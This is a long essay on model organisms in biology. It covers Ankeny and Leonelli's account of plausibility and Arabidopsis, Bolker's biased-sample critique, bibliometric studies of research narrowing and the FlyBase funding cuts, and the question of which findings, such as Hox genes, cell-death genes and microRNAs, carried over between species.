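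### Why *Arabidopsis* had to wait

Ankeny and Leonelli use "plausibility" for the degree to which a research community accepts an organism as a model. Other researchers have to take the organism seriously, and it has to fit the questions, techniques and data they already work with. Ankeny and Leonelli imagine a biologist who chooses a coral because she loves the tropics. That love may keep her working on it for years, but the coral becomes a plausible model only when she persuades colleagues that it could help with problems they care about.

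An organism can be plausible as a model before there is much evidence for it, as the worm C. elegans was in its early years. Ankeny and Leonelli doubt that anyone could devise a general measure of plausibility, because citation counts, for example, would reflect one field's idea of success.

Their main example is *Arabidopsis*, a small weed. The botanist Friedrich Laibach began systematically collecting its natural variants in the late 1930s. He was impressed by how much the plants varied, and thought that their short generations and simple genetics would help him find out why. An annual newsletter about the plant started in the 1960s, and its first editorial called *Arabidopsis* the "botanical Drosophila". Although the plant had enthusiastic promoters by then, most plant biologists took no interest in it for another twenty years.

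Ankeny and Leonelli identify two obstacles to research on *Arabidopsis*. After the Second World War, most plant research was about breeding crops, and funders saw no commercial future in *Arabidopsis*, a weed. The plant also seemed to resist the chemicals that geneticists used to cause mutations in other species, so it could take months to get a few mutants. Many biologists turned to maize, tomatoes or yeast.

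In 1986 researchers found a simple way to make *Arabidopsis* mutants, using a bacterium that inserts DNA into the plant's cells. At about the same time the US National Science Foundation decided to fund *Arabidopsis* research generously, after lobbying by James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA. The plant's supporters recruited animal geneticists by promising them less competition and a field they could organize afresh. Within five years Britain, Germany, Japan and the European Union were also funding the research. An international project to sequence the genome began in 1990 and finished in 2000, making *Arabidopsis* the first plant with a complete sequence.

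The plant was much the same in 1990 as in 1965, so its natural traits can't fully explain the change. But the technique and the money arrived at almost the same time, so we can't tell from this case alone what effect either would have had without the other.

The history of maize suggests that money and an established community were not enough. Maize was popular with geneticists in the 1950s and 1960s because its large chromosomes are visible under a microscope. When biologists wanted to sequence whole genomes, the size of its genome became a handicap that advocacy could not remove, and *Arabidopsis* became the better choice because its genome is small.

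### An organism without a place

Laboratories can pool their results only if they keep their organisms in similar conditions. Their experiments therefore leave out climate, soil and most other species, including many of the microbes that would normally live on or in the organism. Ankeny and Leonelli call the result "placelessness" and consider it the largest source of uniformity in model organism research. In their view, it also allows geneticists, physiologists and embryologists to combine their findings about one organism.

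The omission also affects later research. Many databases contain little systematic information about the conditions of each experiment, partly because researchers assumed that laboratories were much alike. A botanist who wants to know whether a mutant grew slowly because of its genes or because the room was cold may find no record of the temperature.

Ankeny and Leonelli go further and claim that biologists who borrow a tool from model organism research also commit themselves to its underlying view of organisms as uniform, genetically conserved and separable from their surroundings. They credit an anonymous reviewer with the objection that a tool can be useful without representing anything. For example, biologists have used the homeobox, a DNA sequence first found in fly genes that control development, to look for similar genes in hundreds of other animals.

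The objection seems right about cases like this. Someone who searches a snail's DNA for a fly sequence assumes only that the two might be similar enough to match, and the search tests that assumption. The claim is more convincing as a point about what biologists pay attention to. Such a search can find genes but not the effects of diet or temperature, and a biologist who relies on these tools may stop looking for those effects.

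### Exemplars, surrogates and common ancestors

In 2009 Bolker distinguished two ways of using an animal as a model. An exemplar represents a larger group, and biologists study it to find patterns the whole group shares. A surrogate substitutes for a particular species, usually humans, when experiments on that species would be unethical or impractical. Researchers who use surrogates often want a treatment that works, and may not need to understand the mechanism behind it.

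Ankeny and Leonelli object that model organisms often serve as both exemplars and surrogates, and that "surrogate" mostly describes rodents in medical research. This is true, but the distinction is still useful because the two roles require different evidence. A mouse used as an exemplar of mammals should be a fairly typical mammal. If it is a surrogate for patients in a test of liver damage, it only needs a liver that responds to the drug as a human liver does, and may be very unusual in other ways.

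The philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie proposed in 2015 that common ancestry makes model organisms distinctive. A biologist who generalizes from flies to other animals treats the fly as a specimen of a larger class, whose members resemble each other because they are related.

Ankeny and Leonelli agree that ancestry is essential but argue that it is not enough, because it does not explain when and why researchers come to consider an organism useful. Few researchers wanted *Arabidopsis* in 1965, for example, but many did by 1990, though its ancestry had not changed. Levy and Currie can accept this, because they mainly aim to explain what justifies an inference from one species to another, not why a community adopts a species.

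Ankeny and Leonelli confuse the two questions in one part of their 2020 book. They borrow the idea of a "key" from the philosophers Roman Frigg and James Nguyen. A key works like the scale on a map, which converts a distance on paper into a distance on the ground. For model organisms, it converts a fact about the worm into a claim about, say, humans. Evolutionary conservation belongs in such a key. They also include institutions and funding agencies, which seem out of place because a grant can pay for the research that finds a human counterpart to a worm gene but does not affect whether the counterpart exists.

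The philosopher Marcel Weber explains more fully how ancestry supports general claims. In a 2005 book, he argues that biologists reach these claims by reasoning from evolutionary conservation rather than by checking one species after another. Suppose a gene does the same job in flies and mice. Their lineages separated more than 500 million years ago, so the simplest explanation is usually that their common ancestor already had the gene. Squid and starfish descend from the same ancestor, so they should have the gene too, unless they lost it. Two distantly related species can therefore support a conclusion about most animals.

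Weber also allows that researchers may adopt a species for local or accidental reasons, and that the choice may be justified later if the species supports useful research in many laboratories. He calls this vindication. It requires results, whereas a community can find an organism plausible before it has produced any.

### Bolker's biased sample

In *Model Systems in Developmental Biology* (1995), Bolker questioned generalizing from a few convenient animals to animals in general. Developmental biologists prefer species whose embryos develop quickly and uniformly. These criteria are sensible, but they tend to go with other traits. An animal that develops very quickly may have to determine early what each of its cells will become, and may have little time to adjust to its surroundings. Biologists who choose animals for speed and uniformity are therefore also choosing them for these other traits,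 even unintentionally. From studying such animals, they are likely to conclude that development mostly follows internal instructions and that the environment matters little.

She was therefore objecting that the sample was biased as well as small, and adding more species does not necessarily correct a bias. Suppose that one animal species in six develops fast, and that 90% of the fast species settle their cells' fates early but only 30% of the slow ones do. Early settling then occurs in 40% of all species. A biologist who studies ten fast species will find it in about nine of them, and may conclude that nearly all animals develop this way. Studying a hundred fast species would only make the biologist more confident in the same wrong conclusion. Studying three or four slow species would be more informative. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the problem arises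 whenever the trait that makes an animal convenient is correlated with the trait under study.

Some evidence points to such a bias. Ankeny and Leonelli accept that the fly and the worm are highly specialized animals. They also cite the biologist Scott Gilbert, who observed that most traditional model organisms immediately separate the cells that will become eggs and sperm from the rest of the body. This makes them poor subjects for studying how animals differ in this respect. Biologists who promote the cricket *Gryllus bimaculatus* as a new model organism describe its development as more typical of insects than the fly's.

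### Does conservation answer the argument?

Findings about many genes in model organisms do apply to other species. If flies and mice both inherited a gene from a common ancestor, it hardly matters that flies are unusual in other ways. For example, the worm C. elegans develops rigidly, but its cell-death genes were still a good guide to human ones.

Weber's argument from conservation works only if two species share a feature because they inherited it. If fast development itself favours fixing cell fates early, two fast-developing species could have evolved this feature separately, and their common ancestor may not have had it. Their similarity would then be poor evidence about slow-developing species, however distantly the two fast-developing species are related.

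With genes, biologists can usually rule this out, because long stretches of similar DNA are very unlikely to arise twice by chance. Ruling it out is much harder for the timing of development or an embryo's sensitivity to temperature. The natural test is to study slower-developing relatives of the standard species, such as crickets as a comparison for the fly.

Biologists can also learn little from conservation about features that the standard species lack. If flies and worms have both lost some way of adjusting their development to their surroundings, studying only these two will not reveal it, even if most other animals still have it. Bolker's argument is therefore weak against claims about genes and basic cell processes, but much stronger against claims about how embryos respond to their surroundings.

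A biased sample can sometimes be an advantage. Ankeny and Leonelli take up a suggestion by the biologists Ronald Jenner and Matthew Wills that researchers should choose questions to suit the peculiarities of their organisms. The worm, unlike many animals, develops in nearly the same way under very different conditions, which makes it a good subject for studying how such stability evolves.

### Accepted or accurate?

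Bolker raised a more basic objection in her review of the 2020 book. She wrote that Ankeny and Leonelli judge a model by what scientists believe about it, while scientists want to know whether it is valid. By valid, she meant that its biology matches that of other species closely enough for results to apply to them.

She also thought the book neglected the drawbacks of leaving out the environment. If model organisms are good only for studying uniform creatures in constant surroundings, they should be of limited use to medicine, because people vary a great deal and their surroundings affect them. She doubted that some traits the book lists as natural, such as ease of storage, belong to the organism itself. A sea animal may be easy to keep at a marine laboratory with running seawater but very hard to keep anywhere else.

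Bolker did value the book as an account of how scientists work. Ankeny and Leonelli also anticipated part of her complaint, since they say that a community may accept a model without good evidence for it. But this leaves them without a clear way to tell when a community has made a mistake.

One of their own examples, the use of mice to study alcoholism, illustrates the difficulty. Mice are reluctant to drink alcohol if they can have water. In 1979 the researcher Theodore Cicero set out conditions that an animal model of alcoholism should meet:

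- The animal drinks alcohol voluntarily, in amounts that produce significant levels in the blood.
- It drinks for the effect, and not for the taste or the calories.
- It will work to get alcohol.
- It develops tolerance, and has withdrawal symptoms when it stops.

Researchers could agree on these conditions without agreeing on what causes alcoholism in people, and the mouse became a plausible model. But a mouse could meet all the conditions and still drink for reasons that have little to do with human addiction. Ankeny and Leonelli concede that some might see such arrangements as ad hoc, a way to keep a genetic research programme going. Deciding whether they are right would require comparing the causes of drinking in mice and humans, which is the kind of evidence Bolker was asking for.

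### Putting the environment back

Some researchers have since relaxed the standardization that Bolker criticized. Ankeny and Leonelli end their book with newer uses of the standard species, including several in which researchers study the environment. A collection of wild *C. elegans* strains, with their genome sequences, lets biologists compare natural populations. Other researchers study how wild mice become resistant to rodent poisons, or how fruit fly species that live only in certain climates might cope with global warming.

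Leonelli has also described how plant scientists use *Arabidopsis* as a baseline for other plants. They start from what they know about its genes to investigate why barley needs a cold spell before it flowers, or how a tall African grass grows fast enough to be a possible biofuel. *Arabidopsis* can serve this purpose without being typical, as long as scientists know it well enough to notice how other plants differ.

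Ankeny and Leonelli regard this as fulfilling an old plan, because researchers had always intended to compare model organisms with other species. They cite joint projects from the 1990s and 2000s, including a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do in different organisms. These projects are good evidence of an interest in comparing genes, but they offer little evidence of an interest in the environment, which seems to have developed more recently.

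### What happened when the money stopped

Comparisons between species depend heavily on databases, and Ankeny and Leonelli claim that databases, like the rest of the repertoire, depend on steady funding. Recent events in the United States have tested this claim.

Funding for model organism databases was already shrinking. BioEd Online's *Funding for model organism databases in trouble* reported in 2016 that the NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute was spending $17.6 million a year on five databases and planned to cut this by 30–40%. Researchers responded with an open letter, which had 11,078 signatures according to Genes to Genomes' *Action alert support model organism database funding*. The NIH grant records *FlyBase* (2020) and *FlyBase* (2024) list awards of about $3.3 million and $2.1 million for FlyBase, the main fruit fly database, though these figures may leave out supplementary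 grants.

In May 2025 the NIH terminated its grants to Harvard University, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration. One of the grants funded FlyBase, including its teams at Indiana University and at Cambridge in England. This is an unusually good test because the decision had nothing to do with flies. Funders may drop an organism because scientists are already losing interest in it, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect.

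Harvard laid off eight FlyBase staff, according to Briefly's *Model organism databases face budget cuts and closures*, a summary of an article in *Nature*. The team appealed for donations. The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux* reported that the American groups had raised about $150,000, roughly 7% of the 2024 award. Together with the money raised in England, this was enough to keep the remaining staff for at least a year. But FlyBase (2025) named six long-standing team members who had left, and their experience will be hard to replace.

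FlyBase (2026) announced in March that the American teams had regained their federal funding but the Cambridge team had not. Cambridge had done most of the work of adding new findings, so FlyBase asked laboratories to contribute $250 a year for each person who works on flies. It warned that without these contributions the database would stay frozen and gradually become less useful. FlyBase was still publishing updates in June 2026.

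The worm database, WormBase, has published its last separate release and is moving to the Alliance of Genome Resources, which combines several organism databases. FlyBase plans to do the same. The Alliance's *Announcing the Final Release of WormBase* says that some features will be dropped to make the database easier to maintain. By contrast, Genes to Genomes' *From Arabidopsis to Zea mays, there's a knowledgebase for that* describes recent additions of tools or updates to genomes in the databases for *Arabidopsis*, *Xenopus* and other species.

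These events are strong evidence that a database needs steady funding, but not yet that an organism loses its standing without it. Laboratories could still get flies, and the NIH gave extra money to the main American stock centre, which helped to pay FlyBase staff at Indiana. Researchers' willingness to donate also suggests that the cooperative habits in a repertoire can make up for some lost funding, at least for a while. If FlyBase froze for several years and fly research continued much as before, Ankeny and Leonelli would have overestimated how much the parts of a repertoire depend on each other.

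## Counts of papers and grants: did research narrow?

Critics such as Bolker suspected that official model organisms crowd out other species. This could mean that biologists study fewer species than they used to, that they publish fewer papers on unofficial species, or only that those papers make up a smaller share of a growing literature. Several teams have tested the claim by counting papers, grants or DNA sequences, and the answer depends a good deal on which meaning they tested.

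### Official status and the journal *GENETICS*

Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014), in *Publication trends in model organism research*, tracked about 40 years of publications on the organisms that NIH had designated as models. They found that designation did not guarantee growth in publications. *Model organism databases*, which discusses their results, lists fission yeast, *Neurospora*, *Dictyostelium* and even budding yeast among the official organisms whose publication output stayed roughly constant. It is also hard to compare output before and after designation, because Dietrich and his colleagues date the designation to 1990, about a decade earlier than other accounts do.

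The amount of research can grow even when the number of papers stays constant. Biologists publish about 500 papers a year on fission yeast. Until the mid-1990s, a typical paper described the cloning of a single gene and a little about what the gene did. Curators of the fission yeast database now extract many more findings from each paper.

Dietrich and his colleagues also looked at which organisms appeared in the journal *GENETICS* from 1960 onwards. The number of papers on organisms without official status fell sharply, but the diversity of species did not. According to *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms*, model organisms were the subject of about half of articles in the 1960s and 1970s and three quarters from 1990.

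It may seem odd that papers on other species could fall without any loss of diversity, but both can happen if diversity means the number of different species. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers in an early year and 100 in a later one:

| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on each of two model organisms | 25 | 40 |
| Papers on each of ten other species | 5 | 2 |
| Total papers on other species | 50 | 20 |
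| Number of species | 12 | 12 |

In *GENETICS*, papers on other species fell by 60%. The journal still covers twelve species but publishes less work on each. That is a loss, because a species that few people study is unlikely to get shared mutants, a genetic map or a database. But this is only one journal, and some biologists who worked on other species may have started publishing elsewhere.

Telis, Lehmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Bibliometric History of the Journal GENETICS*, covered a longer period of the same journal. They searched 18,698 titles and abstracts from 1916 to 2016 for words associated with each organism, and calculated the share of each decade's papers that mentioned it. The fly's share was stable throughout the century, while the shares of *E. coli*, budding yeast, *C. elegans* and *Arabidopsis* grew enormously from almost nothing. Some of the change was one standard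 organism replacing another. Maize accounted for almost all mentions of plants in the first decade, and *Arabidopsis* for nearly half of them in the last. *Neurospora* was prominent in the 1950s and then declined, though it was later included on the NIH list.

This method is poor at detecting crowding out, because Telis and colleagues tracked only organisms that appeared in more than four papers a year. That excludes most of the species that might have been crowded out. They also counted *D. pseudoobscura* and *D. melanogaster* together as flies, so their figures don't show Dobzhansky's move to a wild species. Part of the recent decline of *E. coli* may be due to its success, since researchers who use it as a routine tool tend to mention it only in the methods section.

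Both studies of *GENETICS* singled out some organisms, but the boundary between model organisms and the rest is not obvious. Davies (2007), in *Developmental biologists' choice of subjects approximates to a power law*, examined developmental biology journals at ten-year intervals from 1965 to 2005. A few species received a great deal of attention and many received very little, with no gap between the two groups. The size of the decline in "other" species may therefore depend on which species are counted as "other". This doesn't undermine Ankeny and Leonelli's definition, which is about how a research community works, not how much it publishes.

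### Neuroscience: papers moved before grants

Farris examined whether the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose mission includes research with no practical aim, had kept funding work on unusual species as medical research narrowed. Farris identified the species in the NSF's neuroscience and behaviour awards for every other year from 1997 to 2017 by reading the award abstracts, or the researcher's papers if the abstract didn't name an animal. The share of awards for four "genetic model organisms", the mouse, zebrafish, fruit fly and *C. elegans*, rose from 17% to almost 28%.

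The totals suggest an explanation for this pattern other than four species taking grants from all the others. The table combines Farris's award totals and percentages with the counts of US neuroscience papers on insects.

| | 1997 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All NSF neuroscience and behaviour awards | 200 | 70 |
| Awards for the four genetic model organisms | about 34 | about 20 |
| All other awards | about 166 | about 50 |
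| US papers on the fruit fly | 53 | 106 |
| US papers on all other insects | 28 | 16 |

The other awards, which include those for work on crickets and electric fish, fell from 166 to about 50 in 2017, almost entirely because the total number of awards shrank. If the four species had kept their 1997 share, there would still have been only about 58 other awards in 2017. The programs' budget was flat after inflation, at least until 2011, but the NSF was making larger awards and therefore fewer of them. Grants to single investigators fell from a peak of 160 in 1993 to 30 in 2017.

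Fruit fly papers also added to insect research more than they replaced papers on other insects. US laboratories published 53 more papers on the fruit fly and 12 fewer on other insects. Even if every lost paper was by someone who had switched to fruit flies, switching would explain less than a quarter of the growth in fruit fly papers.

Papers on other insects and fish were already declining before the NSF's awards began to shift in about 2000. Grants fund research that is published some years later, so if the NSF had started the change, the grants should have shifted first. Farris therefore traces the shift to researchers and journals. New ways to alter genes in flies, worms and mice, developed in the 1980s and 1990s, gave researchers a good reason to switch to those animals. Counts of published papers can't separate researchers' preferences from editors' preferences, because they leave out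 rejected papers.

The order of events is better evidence about the NSF than about the NIH. NIH neuroscience awards for the rat, the chicken and *Xenopus* began to decline only after 2003, well after papers on these animals had. But awards for the four genetic model organisms were already rising in 1995, the first year for which Farris collected NIH data, so the NIH may have been drawing researchers towards those species before then.

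Farris counts the rat, the chicken and *Xenopus* as official model organisms that lacked the genetic tools of the other four. Papers on all three declined, which suggests that tools mattered more than official status and fits Dietrich's finding that designation did not guarantee growth. Papers on these three also declined outside the United States, so American funders can't be the whole explanation. But papers on insects other than the fruit fly, and on fish other than the zebrafish, fell significantly only in the United States. Something about American research seems to have particularly discouraged work on these animals, and funding is an obvious candidate.

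Farris's method has two weaknesses. The "other" awards include purely computational projects, so counting them overstates the amount of research on unusual animals. For the official species, Farris counted papers by searching titles, which missed 36 to 39 papers in samples of 100 mouse papers. The error was about the same in 2005, 2011 and 2017, so it probably didn't distort the trend after 2005, but it could have done so in the 1990s, when the shift began.

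### More species in biomedicine as a whole

Peirson and colleagues (2017), in *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about a much larger body of work. They used software that recognizes organism names to analyse the biomedical literature since 1975. They found that the diversity of species had increased substantially, and they rejected the idea that a handful of model organisms dominates the field. Peirson adds, in *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* (2017), that the increase slowed in the 1990s, possibly because of changes in funding.

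They also found that NIH-funded research may use a considerably less diverse set of organisms than biomedicine in general. NIH's priorities could be narrowing what its grantees study, or people who work on unusual species could be applying to other funders. A larger collection of papers usually contains more species, even if biologists' habits are the same, so a fair comparison has to allow for the number of papers in each group and for the growth of the literature since 1975.

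Authors often leave the species out of titles and abstracts, which is a further problem for counts that rely on them. *Titles and abstracts of scientific reports ignore variation among species* found that 39% of articles in several 2012 issues of the journal *Cell*, and 43% in 2014, named no species in either place. In *Nature Genetics* the figures were 17% and 13%. Researchers probably have more reason to name an unusual animal than a mouse. If so, counts based on titles and abstracts understate the share of research that uses the standard species, making the literature look more diverse than it is.

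### Did funding for flies fall?

By 2015 fly researchers worried that they too were losing support. That year Genes to Genomes reported an estimate by Michael Wangler, Shinya Yamamoto and Hugo Bellen that NIH funding for fruit fly research had fallen by around 30% in five years, compared with 15% for all fields. In 2016 the fly geneticist Allan Spradling credited 60 years of broad NIH support for research on many species with a revolution in biology and asked why the agency was now narrowing that support, according to ASCB's *Researcher Who Made the Fly Fly Again in Genetics Criticizes NIH Narrowing*.

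Wangler and his colleagues searched grant records for keywords, which misses any fly grant whose record doesn't mention flies. NIH staff then searched verified grant records with more sophisticated methods and found no reduction. *Meeting Report* (2016) summarizes the results as NIH's director, Francis Collins, presented them to a conference of geneticists that July. Funding for *C. elegans* was steady, zebrafish grants were increasing, and almost half of all projects funded by R01s, NIH's standard research grants, used mice. Collins also said that applications to work on flies, worms or zebrafish succeeded more often than average.

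Genes to Genomes' *Policy Points* (2016) objected to that last comparison. A disproportionate share of model organism grants comes from NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funded 29.6% of applications in 2015, compared with 18% for NIH as a whole and 13% for the National Cancer Institute. Fly researchers might therefore do well merely because they apply to an institute that funds a larger share of applications.

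The institute's own figures partly resolve this objection. NIGMS (2018) compared R01 applications from 2008 to 2015 and had at least two people read each application on rarely studied organisms. Applications on flies, *Xenopus* and zebrafish succeeded 26.1% of the time, against 22.9% for the whole institute, so they still had an advantage, though a smaller one. Applications on 17 such rarely studied organisms, including the hagfish, the bobtail squid and the axolotl, succeeded 20.4% of the time.

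NIGMS points out that the award rate for rare organisms was not significantly different from the others. But with only 31 awards from 152 applications, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 27%, which is compatible with a serious disadvantage or none. Rare organisms drew only those 152 applications, about one per organism per year, while the three standard animals drew 2,701, so most of the narrowing had happened before any reviewer saw a proposal. Reviewers might still be partly responsible, since biologists who expect a proposal on hagfish to fail may not write one.

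Fly funding may not have held up as well as Collins said. Success rates can be high even as support falls if fewer people apply, and both sides had an interest in the answer. But NIH had a better method of identifying fly grants than the keyword search, so its count deserves more weight.

### *Arabidopsis* after its peak

In plant science, one standard organism became less prominent. Shiu and Lehti-Shiu (2024), in *Assessing the evolution of research topics in a biological field*, trained software to pick out plant science papers from PubMed and obtained 421,658 records up to 2020. They searched these records for the names of plant groups and divided them into 50 periods with equal numbers of papers, so that the field's growth would not distort the trends.

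The genus *Arabidopsis* appears in 13% of the records, more than any other genus. Its share rose from the late 1980s, when its supporters were promoting it, and has declined since 2011. The number of *Arabidopsis* papers has stayed about the same since then, while research on other plants has grown. In the United States, the decline began in about 2005 and was steeper.

Two explanations seem likely. Genome sequences and better methods for altering genes made other plants easier to study, and the decline coincided with an increase in draft genomes. Funding may also have mattered, because the number of NSF grants that mention *Arabidopsis* rose and fell almost exactly in step with its share of US papers. Unlike the neuroscience data, these data do not show whether grants or papers changed first. Funders might have led researchers away from the plant, or they might have received fewer proposals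 about it.

Shiu and Lehti-Shiu's sample comes from PubMed, which contains relatively little work on plant ecology, evolution or classification, the areas in which botanists are most likely to study wild species. When Shiu and Lehti-Shiu checked 100 records by hand, they also found that the software had error rates of 10% to 15%. These problems probably make plant science look more concentrated than it is, but they can't easily explain why *Arabidopsis* rose and then fell.

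### What cheap sequencing changed

Many biologists expected cheap DNA sequencing to weaken the distinction between model organisms and other species. David, Wilson and Halanych tested this in *Sequencing Disparity in the Genomic Era*, using the Sequence Read Archive, a public database where researchers deposit raw sequences. They examined about 1.8 million entries from 2010 to 2018, covering animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, but excluding humans. Each entry is labelled with a species, so species are much easier to identify here than in abstracts.

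The number of species sequenced in a year rose from 453 to 9,696. But the entries became less evenly spread among species, and the share from the most-sequenced 1% of species rose from 49.7% in 2010 to 80.4% in 2017. David and colleagues conclude that genomics is becoming more focused on a few species, even as it covers more species overall.

Part of this increase comes from how it was measured. One percent of 453 species is four or five, while one percent of 9,696 is 97, so the top group grew about twentyfold. Evenness also falls when biologists sequence thousands of new species once each, even though no species loses entries. Each entry is one sequenced sample rather than a study, so a single large mouse project can add hundreds.

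Their figures for individual species avoid the first two problems. The mouse accounted for 28.9% of all entries and was the only one of the thirteen NIH organisms whose share grew. The shares of the fruit fly and *C. elegans* fell the most. Sequencing seems to have spread to thousands of new species while also becoming more concentrated on the mouse, at the expense of the older invertebrate models.

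More recent data confirm the spread. Nery and colleagues counted the genomes of organisms with complex cells in a US public database in October 2025 and found the number had grown exponentially in recent years, though many groups of invertebrates were still underrepresented. They also describe how CRISPR has extended gene editing to new species since 2012. Earlier methods required researchers to engineer a new protein for each site they wanted to cut, which was practical mainly in well-established model organisms. With CRISPR, they need only a short piece of RNA that matches the site.

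A sequenced genome, however, does not show that any laboratory breeds the species, edits its genes or will still be studying it in ten years. Shiu and Lehti-Shiu found that the number of plant genera in the literature rose quickly from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s and then levelled off, even though sequencing kept getting cheaper.

### Questions that leave no record

These studies all count organisms, but critics of model organisms worry mainly about the range of questions that biologists study. Shiu and Lehti-Shiu found that botanists tend to study flowering and the daily clock in *Arabidopsis*, the genetics of disease resistance in wheat and rice, and certain viruses in tobacco. Botanists who switch plants are therefore likely to switch questions too. But the connection is loose, because a hundred papers on fruit flies might cover more questions than a hundred papers that are each on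 a different insect.

Farris argues that biologists may not pursue questions they can't adapt to a genetic model organism. This is plausible, but publication counts can't confirm it, because a question that nobody pursued produced no paper. Rejected grant applications would show some of what biologists wanted to study but couldn't, though not the projects they dropped before applying or the questions that never occurred to biologists trained on flies.

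## Comparisons across species: which findings carried over

Counts of papers show which organisms biologists studied, but not whether the results held for other species. Biologists have tested this many times since the 1960s by checking other species for findings from standard organisms. The results were sometimes surprising, both when findings carried over and when they didn't.

### The genetic code, the elephant and split genes

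The genetic code is the set of rules by which cells translate each three-letter sequence of RNA into one amino acid, the building block of proteins. Biochemists worked out most of it between 1961 and 1966, largely by adding artificial RNA to extracts of *E. coli*. For example, RNA made only of the letter U produced a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine, so UUU had to stand for phenylalanine.

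Jacques Monod expected findings in *E. coli* to hold everywhere. Lee and Vaughen quote his remark that "What is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant". In 1967 Marshall Nirenberg's group found that a clawed frog and a guinea pig both read the genetic code almost exactly as *E. coli* does. Researchers later found exceptions, such as in human mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, where UGA stands for an amino acid instead of "stop", its meaning in most other places. The exceptions are few and small because a mutation that changed the meaning of one three-letter word would alter thousands of proteins at once, which an organism would be very unlikely to survive.

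Nothing comparable forces genes to be laid out in the same way across species. In *E. coli* a gene is normally one continuous stretch of DNA, and most biologists assumed that animal genes were too. In 1977 two groups, led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, were studying an adenovirus, which infects human cells and relies on them to process its RNA. They let the virus's RNA messages pair with its DNA and examined the result under an electron microscope. Messages from continuous genes would have matched the DNA along their whole length, but stretches of DNA bulged out in loops because the messages contained nothing that matched them. The cell had copied the whole region into RNA, cut out some pieces and joined the rest.

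Other groups soon found split genes in rabbits and chickens. Most human genes are split, and the pieces the cell discards, called introns, are usually much longer in total than the pieces it keeps. Work on *E. coli* had not led biologists to expect this because introns are so rare in bacteria. They could have found a hint in T4, a standard phage with introns in a few of its genes, but they found the first of these only in 1984, when they already knew that introns existed.

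### Genes that lay out the body

Biologists underestimated how much findings about animal development would carry over between species. In 1963 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that it was futile to look for corresponding genes except in very close relatives. Flies and mice are built so differently that few people expected the same genes to set the body plan of both.

Fly geneticists had long kept mutants in which one body part replaces another, such as *Antennapedia*, which grows legs where its antennae should be. When they isolated the genes responsible in the early 1980s, they found that these genes share a DNA sequence of about 180 base pairs, the homeobox. They then found the same sequence in vertebrates. The genes that determine what each region along the body becomes are now called Hox genes. In both flies and mice, their order along the chromosome matches the order of the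 regions they control from head to tail.

A similar sequence does not prove that two genes do the same job, so biologists tested genes from one species in another. In 1990 William McGinnis and his colleagues put a mouse Hox gene into flies and switched it on throughout the body. The flies grew legs in place of antennae, much as they do when their own *Antennapedia* gene is active in the head. This is much stronger evidence of a shared function than a similar sequence, because the mouse protein had to work with the fly's other genes to produce a leg. The legs were fly legs, so the Hox gene selects which body part forms without specifying how to build it.

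Biologists also found many genes in the fly that they had not set out to find. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* describes searches in the late 1970s and early 1980s for mutations that disturb the pattern of hairs and tiny teeth on a fly larva. The searches produced 600 mutants in 120 genes. Many of these genes belong to systems that cells use to signal to each other, including Notch, Hedgehog and Wnt. All of these systems also have important roles in vertebrates.

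A gene shared by two species can have a different role in each. The Toll system helps establish which side of a fly embryo becomes the back and which the belly. In most animals, including adult flies, it also helps fight infection. Vertebrates form body segments by a different process from *Drosophila*, even though they use some of the same signals.

The gene *bicoid* carried over even less. A mother fly deposits its RNA at the front of the egg, and the resulting protein becomes more dilute as it spreads backwards. Genes in the embryo respond to different concentrations, so which genes are active in each region depends on its distance from the front. An embryo whose mother lacked *bicoid* develops no head or thorax. The protein was the first clear case of a substance whose concentration determines what cells become, and textbooks have used it ever since to explain how embryos get their pattern.

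Most insects lack *bicoid*, the gene that marks the front of the egg in the fruit fly *Drosophila*. It exists only in one large group of flies, and arose from a duplicated Hox gene that had already taken on a different role. Beetles and mosquitoes form their heads without it. In the midge *Chironomus*, an unrelated gene, *panish*, does a similar job, and embryos without *panish* grow a second tail end instead of a head. The fruit fly was therefore a poor guide to which gene marks the front of an insect egg, but it did teach biologists something general, since cells in other animals also get their position from gradients.

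### Cell death

Findings about the worm's cell-death genes carried over to mammals, but establishing this also took work in humans. In the 1980s H. Robert Horvitz's laboratory found that the 131 cells that normally die in a worm survive if either of two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, is broken. Another gene, *ced-9*, protects cells that should live. Nobody knew then whether mammals used anything similar.

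Cancer researchers had meanwhile found a human gene, BCL-2, that keeps some tumour cells alive. In 1992 biologists put it into worms, and some cells that should have died survived. The worm gene *ced-9* later turned out to resemble BCL-2. In 1993 Horvitz's group found that another worm gene, *ced-3*, resembles the gene for a human enzyme already known for its role in inflammation, which led biologists to a family of enzymes that dismantle dying cells. Horvitz, Sydney Brenner and John Sulston shared a Nobel Prize in 2002 for their work on the worm.

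Programmed cell death is more elaborate in mammals than in the worm C. elegans. Mammalian cells can start it by releasing a protein from their mitochondria, or when a signal from another cell activates a receptor on their surface. Worms don't seem to use either route. Studying only the worm would reveal the core mechanism but miss much of what triggers it in people, including several steps that drug developers have tried to target.

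### MicroRNAs: seven years as a peculiarity of worms

Worms with a broken *lin-4* gene repeat the cell divisions of their first larval stage and never form a vulva. Worms that lack *lin-14* have roughly the opposite problem and skip those divisions. This suggested that *lin-4* normally reduces *lin-14* activity at the end of the first stage.

While looking for the protein made by *lin-4*, Victor Ambros's laboratory found that the gene instead produces an RNA only about 22 letters long. Gary Ruvkun's laboratory, which was studying *lin-14*, found that the tail of that gene's RNA message contains several sites that partly match *lin-4*. The two laboratories compared sequences and published their results together in 1993. The *lin-4* RNA sticks to the matching sites in the *lin-14* message and reduces the amount of protein the cell makes from it. Biologists now call such short regulatory RNAs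 microRNAs.

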